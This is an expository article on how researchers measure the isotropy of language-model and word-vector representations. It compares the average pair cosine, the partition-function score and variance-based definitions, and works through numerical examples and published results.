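# How the isotropy of neural representations is measured, and why the measures disagree

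## What isotropy means and what is being measured

Isotropy means having no preferred direction. In machine learning, the term describes sets of vectors. A neural network represents a word, sentence or image as a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A set of these vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly in every direction, and anisotropic if it sits to one side of the origin or stretches along some axes more than others.

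Researchers have measured the isotropy of language models' vectors for about a decade, but *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) notes that no metric is universally accepted. Much of the disagreement arises because "isotropy" has several exact meanings. These coincide for a round cloud of vectors centred on the origin but can differ for other shapes.

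### Where the vectors come from

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer replaces a token's vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, two widely studied models from 2018 and 2019, a hidden state has 768 coordinates. The point cloud is the set of vectors that a researcher collects, for example from the table or from one layer, and measures.

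Many studies collect hidden states from running text. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, fed sentences from a series of sentence-similarity tests to BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, and kept a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so "dog" in two different sentences gives two points. Each layer gives its own cloud of points, including the input layer, where the vectors do not yet reflect context. These collections vary enormously in size. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, used 425 million sentences from the training data of Pythia, a family of openly released models, while *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) draws 1,000 pairs of tokens per layer from FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Frequent words make up a large share of such clouds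 because they add a point every time they occur.

Other studies represent each text as a single point, often by averaging the hidden states of all its tokens (mean pooling), as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does for samples of program code. The choice of method can affect the result more than the choice of model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares two ways of extracting a sentence vector from Mamba, a network that carries a running internal state from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, where 1 means that all vectors point the same way, while the mean-pooled outputs averaged 0.453.

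A cloud can also be taken directly from the model's parameters, without any text. The embedding matrix, the lookup table at the input, has one row per vocabulary item. At the output, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last hidden state with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Some models use the same matrix for both purposes, but Pythia has two, so there are two clouds to measure. Each row counts once, so a rare word has as much weight as a common one. The same is true of static word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one vector regardless of context. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined a word2vec collection of three million such vectors, each with 300 coordinates.

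### A small cloud in numbers

The four vectors (6, 5), (2, 1), (5, 2) and (3, 4) illustrate the quantities involved. Their mean is (4, 3), which is at a distance of 5 from the origin. The mean offset consists of this distance and the direction from the origin to the mean. Subtracting the mean from every vector (centring) moves the mean to the origin without changing the shape of the cloud of vectors. The centred vectors are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

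The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average of the squared centred values. Here both variances are (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two centred coordinates, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. It is positive because the cloud stretches along the direction (1, 1). The eigenvalues of the matrix are the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The larger eigenvalue is 4, along (1, 1), and the smaller is 1, along (1, −1), so the first component holds 80 percent of the total variance. A cloud equally wide in all directions would have equal eigenvalues, and its covariance matrix would be a multiple of the identity matrix.

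The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (6, 5) and (2, 1) it is 17/(7.81 × 2.24), or 0.97, and the average over all six pairs is 0.94. After centring, two of the six cosines are −1 and four are 0, for an average of −0.33. The centred directions cancel exactly, but the average is not 0 because it leaves out each vector's cosine with itself. With thousands of vectors, the difference is negligible. Centring does not change the covariance matrix.

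Mean offsets are large in practice. In the static word vectors that Mu and Viswanath tested, the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) found that the mean of GPT-2's vectors for a body of Wikipedia text had coordinates ranging from −32.36 to 198.19.

### Why researchers measure it

Cosine similarity is a standard way to compare meanings, both in search engines and in research on what models have learned, but a cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how the vectors are distributed. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0, context hardly changes that word, but if they average 0.99, its occurrences are less alike than two words picked at random. He therefore subtracted the random-pair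 average as a baseline. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a study that includes the embedding matrices of six recent models, centres the vectors before taking any cosine. The problem persists in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports random-pair averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 multilingual models, at the layers where the languages appear to share most.

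The other motive is to use dimensions efficiently. A model that stores 768 numbers per token but keeps nearly all its variance in a few directions seems to waste the rest. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) describes as naive the argument that an anisotropic space would have more parameters than it needs, since it can use some dimensions badly. Directions with little variance can still carry information. In some of the 21 multilingual models, the top two principal components covered 98 percent of the variance at the layer in question, yet the remaining directions still held information about which language a text was in.

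According to Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect that packs vectors into a narrow cone and spoils similarity comparisons and retrieval. More recent work, they write, allows that anisotropy may be a useful reduction of dimension and that some of the earlier conclusions rest on brittle metrics.

### Four definitions

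Let x be a vector drawn at random from the distribution behind the cloud. Four conditions have all gone by the name of isotropy.

- Rotation invariance: the distribution stays the same under every rotation about the origin. Formally, Qx has the same distribution as x for every orthogonal matrix Q (these include reflections).
- Uniform directions: x/‖x‖, the vector rescaled to length 1, is equally likely to point anywhere on the unit sphere.
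- Constant partition function: Z(c), the sum of exp(c·x) over the cloud, has the same value for every unit vector c.
- Even variance: the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so that the variance is the same along every axis.

Rotation invariance is the strongest of the four and implies the other three. For directions, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard decomposition of a rotation-invariant x into a random length times an independent direction that is uniform on the sphere. For the partition function, any unit vector c can be rotated onto any other unit vector c′. Rotating c has the same effect on the dot product c·x as rotating x the opposite way, which leaves the distribution of x unchanged, so exp(c·x) and exp(c′·x) have the same expected value.

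A rotation-invariant distribution has the same variance in every direction. Since x and −x have the same distribution, the mean equals its own negative and must be zero. The covariance matrix must also stay unchanged under every rotation, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that only multiples of the identity do. *Parseval's Identity and Optimal Transport Maps* (2018) derives the multiple, which is the average squared length divided by the number of dimensions.

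All this assumes that the averages exist, but a rotation-invariant distribution with very heavy tails may have no finite variance, and then the condition on the covariance matrix is undefined. Even if a distribution is rotation-invariant, a finite sample from it cannot be exactly rotation-invariant unless every point sits at the origin, because a small rotation moves the points to places that were empty. A sample can only come close, and needs far more vectors than dimensions to do so.

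The converse of each implication is false. For example, a Gaussian distribution in the plane with centre (10, 0) and the identity as its covariance matrix has even variance. But almost all its points lie in a narrow range of directions from the origin, and the average cosine of random pairs is about 0.99. The expected value of exp(c·x) is nearly 500 million times larger when the unit vector c points towards the centre of the distribution than when it points away.

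Centring fixes that case but not every case. Four points at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), have mean zero and the identity as covariance matrix, but occupy only four directions. Their partition function is nearly, but not exactly, constant: for a unit vector c, the average of exp(c·x) is 1.54 along an axis and 1.59 along a diagonal. The example extends to any number of dimensions, and Vaswani's *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* lists vectors with independent, symmetric ±1 coordinates among the standard examples of isotropy. Equal variance in every direction does not rule out clusters either, since each corner could be a tight group of points. Mickus and Attieh argue that a cloud cannot both have well-defined clusters and be isotropic in this sense. That holds when there are few tight clusters compared with the number of dimensions, because k centres span at most k − 1 dimensions, leaving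 almost no variance in the others.

Even when vectors' directions are uniformly distributed, their lengths can depend on direction. Suppose every direction in the plane is equally common, but vectors pointing to the right have length 2 and vectors pointing to the left have length 1. The mean is then 0.32 to the right of the origin, the variance is 1.15 horizontally and 1.25 vertically, and Z(c) is larger when c points right than when it points left.

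The partition function can also be constant when both the directions and the variance are uneven. Suppose half of the points lie on a ring of radius 1, crowded towards the horizontal axis with a density proportional to 1 + cos 2φ at angle φ. The other half lie on a ring of radius 2, slightly crowded towards the vertical axis with a density proportional to 1 − 0.197 cos 2φ. The effects of the crowding cancel exactly in Z(c) for every c of length 1, but not in the variance, which is 1.28 horizontally and 1.22 vertically, because the exponential in Z(c) gives the outer ring more weight relative to the inner ring than squaring does.

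The balance fails when c has any other length, but the definition through Z(c) tests only one length, so meeting it does not establish that a distribution is rotation-invariant. *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (2017) includes a theorem that a distribution is rotation-invariant if and only if its characteristic function, a close relative of Z(c) with an imaginary exponent, depends only on the length of its argument, for arguments of every length.

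| Cloud in the plane | Rotation invariance | Uniform directions | Constant Z(c), length 1 | Even variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round ball centred on the origin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Round ball far from the origin | no | no | no | yes |
| Four corners of a square | no | no | no | yes |
| All directions, longer on the right | no | yes | no | no |
| Two unevenly filled rings | no | no | yes | no |

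For a Gaussian cloud with mean zero the distinctions vanish: even variance alone makes it rotation-invariant, and everything else follows.

### How papers define the word

The language-model literature began with the Gaussian case. In *RAND-WALK*, a theory of why word vectors work, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) assumed that the vectors "have no preferred direction in space". They modelled each vector as a draw from a spherical Gaussian multiplied by a random scale, which makes the distribution rotation-invariant. They also offered a weaker assumption that can be checked on real vectors, namely that Z(c) is nearly constant for almost all unit vectors c and that the singular values of the matrix of word vectors resemble those of a random matrix. Mu and Viswanath used the condition on Z(c) as their mathematical definition of isotropy, and described the original assumption as "angularly uniform"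 vectors.

Later authors emphasized different aspects of isotropy. Ethayarajh uses "isotropic" to mean "directionally uniform". Machina and Mercer define isotropy as embeddings being "uniformly distributed around the origin", but note that the term is used in two ways. Under cosine similarity, only the directions need to be uniform, while under the partition function the distances must be uniform too.

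Rudman and colleagues define a distribution as isotropic when "variance is uniformly distributed across all dimensions", wherever its mean lies relative to the origin. They accept that this leaves the distribution's shape largely unconstrained, so a Gaussian ball and a uniformly filled cube both count as fully isotropic. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* follows their definition and reports average cosine and isotropy under separate headings.

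Some papers mix these senses of isotropy. Mickus and Attieh describe isotropy as the equal use of all dimensions, and in the next sentence say that every direction is then equally probable, but the square is a counterexample. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) defines an isotropic space as one whose vectors are "uniformly distributed in all directions", and measures isotropy with the partition function.

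## Isotropy as spread of directions: the average cosine of random pairs

Some researchers define isotropy by the vectors' directions from the origin, ignoring their lengths. The shape of the cloud of vectors matters only through its effect on those directions. The usual measure is the average pair cosine, the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors. When every direction is equally common, positive and negative cosines cancel and the average is 0. Ethayarajh pictures vectors with a higher average as lying in a cone around a common axis, which narrows as the average approaches 1.

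*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* calls cosine similarity "a local, relational metric" because it compares individual vectors with each other. Its average over a sample estimates how tightly a language's representations cluster.

### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh compared ELMo, which has two hidden layers, with 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, and counted each model's input layer as layer 0. He left out words that occurred in fewer than five different contexts and estimated each layer's average cosine from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors.

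GPT-2's average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply until, in layer 12, the vectors of two random words pointed in almost the same direction. Higher layers of BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages, although BERT's 11th layer was well above its 12th. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters.

Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's average cosine between random words and found that, in most layers of GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more alike than random words. In BERT and ELMo, their similarity stayed more than 0.20 above this baseline in all but one layer. Self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, fell towards the upper layers of all three models. It was so low in GPT-2's last layer that he called the vectors almost maximally context-specific.

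The evidence for that last conclusion is weaker than it looks. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so an adjusted value cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. Because the baseline was close to 1, the adjusted self-similarity had to be close to 0, however much context affected the words.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate for vectors of equal length whose cosines average 0. Suppose they all gain the same large value in one additional coordinate, which then accounts for a share A of their new squared length. Every cosine c becomes A + (1 − A)c, so the new average is A. Subtracting A removes the shift but leaves the differences between cosines multiplied by 1 − A, which is a hundredfold reduction when A is 0.99. Dividing the result by 1 − A restores the original differences.

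### What the average computes

Let û be a vector x rescaled to length 1. The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their rescaled versions, so the squared length of the sum of all n unit vectors contains the cosine of every ordered pair. It also contains n pairs of a vector with itself, each with a cosine of 1. Removing these gives an exact formula for the average over distinct pairs:

average pair cosine = (‖û₁ + û₂ + … + ûₙ‖² − n) / (n² − n)

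Machina and Mercer used this identity to avoid comparing pairs. A million vectors form about 500 billion pairs, but the formula requires only one pass through the vectors. They summed vectors in batches of a million tokens, then combined the batch sums two at a time, which limits rounding errors.

For large n, the formula reduces to the squared length of the mean unit vector, so the average pair cosine of a large cloud cannot be clearly negative. Its lowest possible value is −1/(n − 1). The mean unit vector points along the axis of the cone, and its length is the vectors' average cosine with that axis. This length is the square root of the average pair cosine. GPT-2's average pair cosine of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.77 with the axis, or an angle of about 39 degrees, which is not a narrow cone. An average of 0.99 corresponds to about 6 degrees.

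How far the cloud sits from the origin largely determines this number. In a space of many dimensions, if no direction holds a dominant part of the variance, random variations in the coordinates nearly cancel in the sum of squares and all vectors have about the same length. The squared length is close to the squared mean offset plus the total variance, which is the sum of the variances along all axes. Rescaling every vector then amounts to dividing the whole cloud by one number, and the result is

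average pair cosine ≈ (mean offset)² / ((mean offset)² + total variance)

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) derives a more general version for texts of several tokens, assuming equal variance in every direction. It reduces to this formula when both texts have one token. The average cosine is 0.5 when the offset equals the square root of the total variance, 0.9 when the offset is three times that, and 0.99 when it is ten times that. How the variance is divided among the axes doesn't affect the average as long as no axis dominates, so a round cloud and one confined to half the dimensions can have the same average. The approximation needs many dimensions. For the four vectors in the previous section, it gives 25/30, or 0.83, while the true average is 0.94.

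*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measured three current models on competitive-programming solutions. It reports both the average pair cosine and the length of the mean vector divided by the vectors' mean length. If all vectors have about the same length, the square of this ratio should match the average pair cosine. Squaring the ends of the ratio's reported ranges gives values that closely match the reported cosines.

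| Model | Average pair cosine, range over layers | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested a looser version of the relation on text, speech and image models. They reasoned that if a shared drift away from the origin explains anisotropy, layers with a longer mean vector should have a higher average pair cosine. Many models fit this prediction, but the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base, most convolutional image networks and GPT-2 showed no significant rank correlation between the two quantities, though the authors doubt that the test suits GPT-2.

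This does not rule out drift in those models. A layer that doubles every vector doubles the mean offset without changing any cosines, so the offset is predictive only relative to the total variance.

The same formula explains why averaging the tokens of a text raises cosines. Averaging n independent tokens leaves the mean offset unchanged but divides the variance by n. In one of Mitra and Kumar's simulations, random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 1 per coordinate and a mean offset of 10. Their formula gives an expected cosine of 0.02 for two single vectors, but 0.71 for two averages of 100 vectors each. Tokens in a real text are not independent, so their cosines should rise less.

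### Centring need not bring the average to 0

Rudman and colleagues object that simply subtracting the mean can make the average pair cosine indicate perfect isotropy. This works for many clouds but not all, because the average pair cosine depends on the mean of the unit vectors, which can be nonzero even after centring sets the mean of the original vectors to zero.

A cloud of points can have a mean of zero and still have a high average cosine. Suppose 90 percent of the points on a line are at +1 and 10 percent are at −9. The mean is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the cloud is already centred. Rescaled to length 1, the points lie at +1 and −1, and their mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average cosine of random pairs is the square of this mean, 0.64. Counting pairs gives the same result, since 82 percent of random pairs lie on the same side, with a cosine of 1, and 18 percent lie on opposite sides, with a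 cosine of −1, which averages to 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

If two tight clusters on a line hold shares p and 1 − p of the points, the average cosine after centring is (1 − 2p)². It rises as the smaller cluster's share shrinks, because a few long vectors can balance many short ones in the mean, but cosine ignores length and counts each vector's direction equally.

Centring brings the average cosine to 0 when the centred vectors all have the same length, or when x and −x are equally likely, as in a Gaussian cloud. In many dimensions, nearly equal lengths are enough to bring it close to 0. The average stays well above 0 when a small group of vectors is far longer than the rest and points the other way.

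### What the squared cosine adds

An average cosine of 0 means that the unit vectors cancel out, which can happen even when their directions are not spread uniformly. If half the vectors in a 768-dimensional space point one way along a single axis and half point the opposite way, the average cosine is 0. Averaging the squared cosines detects this, because every squared cosine is 1.

The average squared cosine, (ûᵢ·ûⱼ)² averaged over all ordered pairs including each vector with itself, is exactly the trace of M², where M is the average of the matrices ûûᵀ. M is the second-moment matrix of the unit vectors, which is like a covariance matrix but without the mean subtracted. Its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the trace of M² is the sum of their squares. This sum is 1 divided by the participation ratio of M, an effective number of dimensions defined as the squared sum of the eigenvalues over the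 sum of their squares. The average squared cosine therefore ranges from 1/d, when all d eigenvalues are equal, to 1, when the vectors all lie on one line.

The average squared cosine equals the square of the mean cosine plus the variance, so it can be calculated for any study that reports the mean and standard deviation of its cosines. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports both for the rows of several input embedding matrices. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for four models with 1,024 coordinates.

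| Embedding matrix | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Average squared cosine | Effective dimensions of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 64 |
| BERT-large, cased | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.037 | 27 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 9 |

These counts are low mostly because RoBERTa's word vectors share a common direction. The average squared cosine is at least the square of the average cosine, so an average cosine of 0.32 already limits the count to about 9.5. The low counts are therefore weak evidence of the cloud's shape, and they don't show that the vectors vary in only nine directions.

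When the average cosine is near 0, the second moment is much more informative. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines the vector that each layer of Llama adds to a token's hidden state. It treats a cosine below −0.1 between the vectors from adjacent layers as a sign that the second layer corrects the first. To check that cutoff, the paper pairs vectors added to different tokens. The cosines of these pairs have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean.

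The cosines between independent uniform directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The observed spread is twice that, which indicates anisotropy even though the average alone would have suggested isotropy. The study finds that each layer's contributions cluster around 500 to 800 dimensions.

Directions can match a uniform distribution in both average cosine and average squared cosine without being uniform. For example, the four corners of a square centred on the origin have an average cosine of 0 and an average squared cosine of 1/2, the same as a full circle.

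### Which coordinates produce a high average

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can measure how much each coordinate contributes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose representations all have 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model in inputs of 128 tokens, drew 500,000 random pairs of token vectors u and v, and averaged the term uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖) for each coordinate i. With many pairs, this average approaches the square of coordinate i of the mean unit vector. A coordinate dominates the average cosine when the axis of the cone lies almost along it.

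The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each model, GPT-2's 11th layer, and two collections of static word vectors with 300 coordinates.

| Cloud | Average pair cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
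| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine, each would supply 0.13 percent of it. Timkey and van Schijndel call the few that supply most of it "rogue dimensions". These coordinates have means far from zero: in XLNet's last layer, one has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084.

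They conclude from these results that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a property of the whole space. They also report that no layer of any model had an average cosine above 0.25 once they removed the five largest contributors.

Their own figures for GPT-2's input layer do not seem to fit. The average cosine there was 0.484, and the three largest coordinates contributed 5.4, 5.1 and 5.1 percent of it. Five coordinates can therefore contribute at most 26 percent, which leaves an average of at least 0.36. The common direction in that layer is spread over many coordinates.

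The split also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a cloud leaves every cosine unchanged but changes the coordinates of the mean unit vector, so the same cone can appear to come from one dimension or from all 768. Machina and Mercer note that the existence of outlier dimensions can depend on the basis. But a transformer's own axes are not arbitrary, because its normalization layers scale each coordinate separately.

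Timkey and van Schijndel found that the first tokens of different inputs point in nearly the same direction in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens in other positions. In many layers, the values of the most variable coordinate fall into two groups, one of which comes from tokens at a particular position or from full stops.

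Centring can fail with this kind of minority. First tokens make up one vector in 128, and if the vectors formed two clusters on a line in that proportion, their average cosine would still be 0.97 after centring. In a real cloud, variation in the other coordinates weakens the effect.

### Comparing raw vectors

The best argument for the average pair cosine is practical. Anyone who compares raw vectors by cosine, for instance to find related sentences, measures angles from the origin. Their comparisons are therefore subject to the effect that the average measures, even if the covariance matrix shows equal variance in every direction.

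The internal states in *Lost in State Space* are an extreme case. The vectors for "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement have first coordinates that differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. Across the study's ten sentences, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.000044, so any ranking by cosine depends on differences of that size.

This problem can affect research findings. Several studies have argued that code models represent other programming languages in a form close to Python. Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 problems, each solved in four languages. The ratio of the solutions' lengths explained between 52 and 75 percent of the variation in how close the other languages seemed to Python, as measured by the cosine of averaged vectors. When they replaced this measure with centred kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of token vectors,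 the relation with length changed sign in the model they examined. The replacement removes both the averaging and the cosine, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from the mean offset alone.

Users can centre their vectors first, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* does before all its comparisons. The average cosine of the raw vectors indicates when this is needed, but not whether the raw cosines still rank pairs sensibly. Adding a constant coordinate to vectors of equal length, as in the earlier calculation, can raise the average to 0.99 without changing the ranking. A search for the nearest vectors would then return the same results, although a fixed threshold such as 0.8 would become useless.

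Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of random pairs before and after removing the coordinates that contributed most to the average. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained only 3 percent of the variance in the original ones in XLNet's last layer, and 5 percent in BERT's 11th layer. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 percent after one coordinate was removed but 23 percent after three were. So in the deeper layers, a few coordinates largely determined which pairs looked similar. Yet setting such coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

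Timkey and van Schijndel also compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring the vectors improved the agreement in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied far more than the rest. Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation worked better, and improved on the raw vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. With this correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, which changed Ethayarajh's picture of upper layers that lose information about word meaning. When they repeated his self-similarity measurements without the five coordinates that contributed most to the cosine, a word's vectors in different sentences remained clearly similar in every layer.

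## Isotropy as a constant partition function

The partition function Z(c), the sum of exp(c·x) over all vectors x in the set, depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, whereas the average pair cosine depends only on direction.

### A model of how text arises

The condition that Z(c) be constant comes from a theory of word vectors by Arora and colleagues. In their model, a point c on the unit sphere represents the current topic and drifts slowly. At each step, word w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the vector for w. Dividing by Z(c), the sum of exp(c·v) over the whole vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

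The theory was meant to explain why the dot product of two word vectors approximates the words' pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. The topic barely changes between neighbouring words, so the probability of seeing w and w′ side by side is the average over all topics c of exp(c·v) exp(c·v′)/Z(c)². The denominator makes this average hard to calculate. If Z(c) is nearly a constant Z, it can be moved outside the average, and the average of exp(c·(v + v′)) over the sphere in d dimensions is about exp(‖v + v′‖²/2d). Similarly, the probability of a single word w is about exp(‖v‖²/2d)/Z. Subtracting the two words' log probabilities from the log probability of the pair gives a mutual information of approximately v·v′/d.

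Arora and colleagues proved that Z(c) is nearly constant for most directions of c, assuming that word vectors are Gaussian with a random scale s. For a fixed c, Z(c) is then a sum of n independent terms and, for a large vocabulary, stays close to its expected value. That value is n times the average of exp(s²‖c‖²/2), which depends on the length of c but not on its direction.

To test it, they trained vectors for 68,430 words on Wikipedia and evaluated Z(c) in 1,000 random directions. Most values fell within 10 percent of the average. They found similar concentration for other word vectors, especially GloVe and CBOW (a version of word2vec). In this test, they set the length of c to 4 divided by the average length of the word vectors, rather than to 1. Doubling every topic vector and halving every word vector leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the length of c matters only relative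 to the lengths of the word vectors.

Z(c) can be nearly constant in random directions even when the spectrum is uneven. For CBOW, the smallest singular value of the word-vector matrix was about a tenth of the singular values' quadratic mean, so the vectors' mean square along the weakest direction was about a hundredth of the average across directions. The theory relies on a separate condition on the singular values to explain why word vectors can solve analogies.

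### The ratio of smallest to largest

Mu and Viswanath turned the condition into a number, the partition score:

partition score = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)), over all c of length 1

The score lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means isotropic. It is stricter than the original theory because a single unusual direction can lower it. It also fixes the length of c at 1, whatever the length of the vectors.

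To show which features of a cloud affect the score, they expanded the exponential as a power series. Let m be the mean offset. To first order, Z(c)/n is 1 plus the dot product of c with the mean vector, which ranges from −m to m, so

partition score ≈ (1 − m) / (1 + m)

This equals 1 only if the mean is zero. The second-order term adds half the mean square of the cloud along c. With σ_min and σ_max as the smallest and largest singular values of the matrix V, whose rows are the n vectors, the approximation becomes

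partition score ≈ (1 − m + σ_min²/2n) / (1 + m + σ_max²/2n)

The formula equals 1 if the mean is zero and all singular values are equal. It is rough even to second order, because it combines the extremes of two terms, and those extremes may occur in different directions.

The expansions led Mu and Viswanath to subtract the mean from word vectors and then remove the few directions with the most variance. This raised the score from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. But the series is a useful approximation only when the dot products c·x are small. For GloVe's mean offset of 3.15, the first-order formula gives −0.52, which is impossible because the score is a ratio of positive numbers.

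### Gaussian clouds

For a Gaussian distribution, the score has an exact form. If x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then c·x is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean c·μ and variance cᵀΣc, and the expected value of exp(c·x) is

exp(c·μ + cᵀΣc/2)

With mean zero, only the variance term remains. For unit vectors c, it ranges from half the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to half the largest, so

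partition score = exp(−(λ_max − λ_min)/2)

If the covariance matrix is the identity, the variance term is the same in every direction and c·μ ranges from −m to m. The score is then exp(−2m).

Suppose a cloud with mean zero has variances of 2 and 1 along its two axes. Its score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Making all the vectors ten times shorter divides the variances by 100 and raises the score to 0.995, while making them ten times longer lowers it to about 2 × 10⁻²². The cloud's shape is the same in all three cases. These values are for the full distribution. In a finite sample of very long vectors, the few that extend farthest along c contribute nearly all of Z(c), so the score mainly reflects them.

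The formula uses the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, not their ratio. Variances of 101 and 100 also give 0.61, although that cloud is almost round. Variances of 0.02 and 0.0001 give 0.99, even though one is 200 times the other. The eigenvalues in between have no effect. In 768 dimensions, a cloud with one variance of 2 and 767 of 1 gets the same score as a cloud with 767 variances of 2 and one of 1.

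Scale probably accounts for much of the gap between word2vec and GloVe. Mu and Viswanath give an average vector length of 2.04 and a mean offset of 0.69 for word2vec, and 8.30 and 3.15 for GloVe. Relative to average length, the offsets are similar, at 34 and 38 percent. If a cloud is symmetric about its mean and c has length 1, the partition function in the direction opposite the mean is exp(−2m) times its value towards the mean, where m is the mean offset. The score therefore cannot exceed exp(−2m), which is 0.25 for word2vec and 0.002 for GloVe. If c has the length that Arora and colleagues used, the limits are 0.07 and 0.05.

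### Which directions to try

The published scores of 0.7 and 0.065 are well above the limits of 0.25 and 0.002. A simpler explanation than asymmetry of the word vectors about their mean, which is also possible, is how the scores were estimated. No formula gives the c that maximizes or minimizes the partition function for an arbitrary set of vectors, so Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of VᵀV. Other researchers draw directions at random.

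The example of a Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions, with identity covariance and a mean offset of 5, shows that the choice matters a great deal. The values below are calculated from the Gaussian formula, not measured.

| Directions tried | Range of c·μ | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| All unit vectors | −5 to 5 | 0.000045 |
| Eigenvectors of VᵀV | 0 to 5, or −5 to 0 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 random directions | about −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

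One eigenvector of VᵀV points along the mean, and the other 767 are perpendicular to it. The negative of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, but software returns only one of the two, so the estimate includes either the direction towards the mean or the one away from it. It therefore comes out as exp(−m), the square root of the true score. Evaluating Z at both c and −c would fix this. For GloVe, exp(−m) is 0.04, fairly close to the published 0.065. The exact score does not change when the cloud rotates, so the rotation failure that Rudman and colleagues report must come from the estimate.

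In high dimensions, most random directions are nearly orthogonal to the mean vector. If the mean vector has length m, its dot product with a random unit vector in d dimensions has a standard deviation of m/√d. The highest and lowest of 1,000 draws lie about 6.5 standard deviations apart, so the estimated partition score is about exp(−6.5m/√d). Random sampling suits the original theory, which concerns most directions, but it cannot find the extremes that define the partition score.

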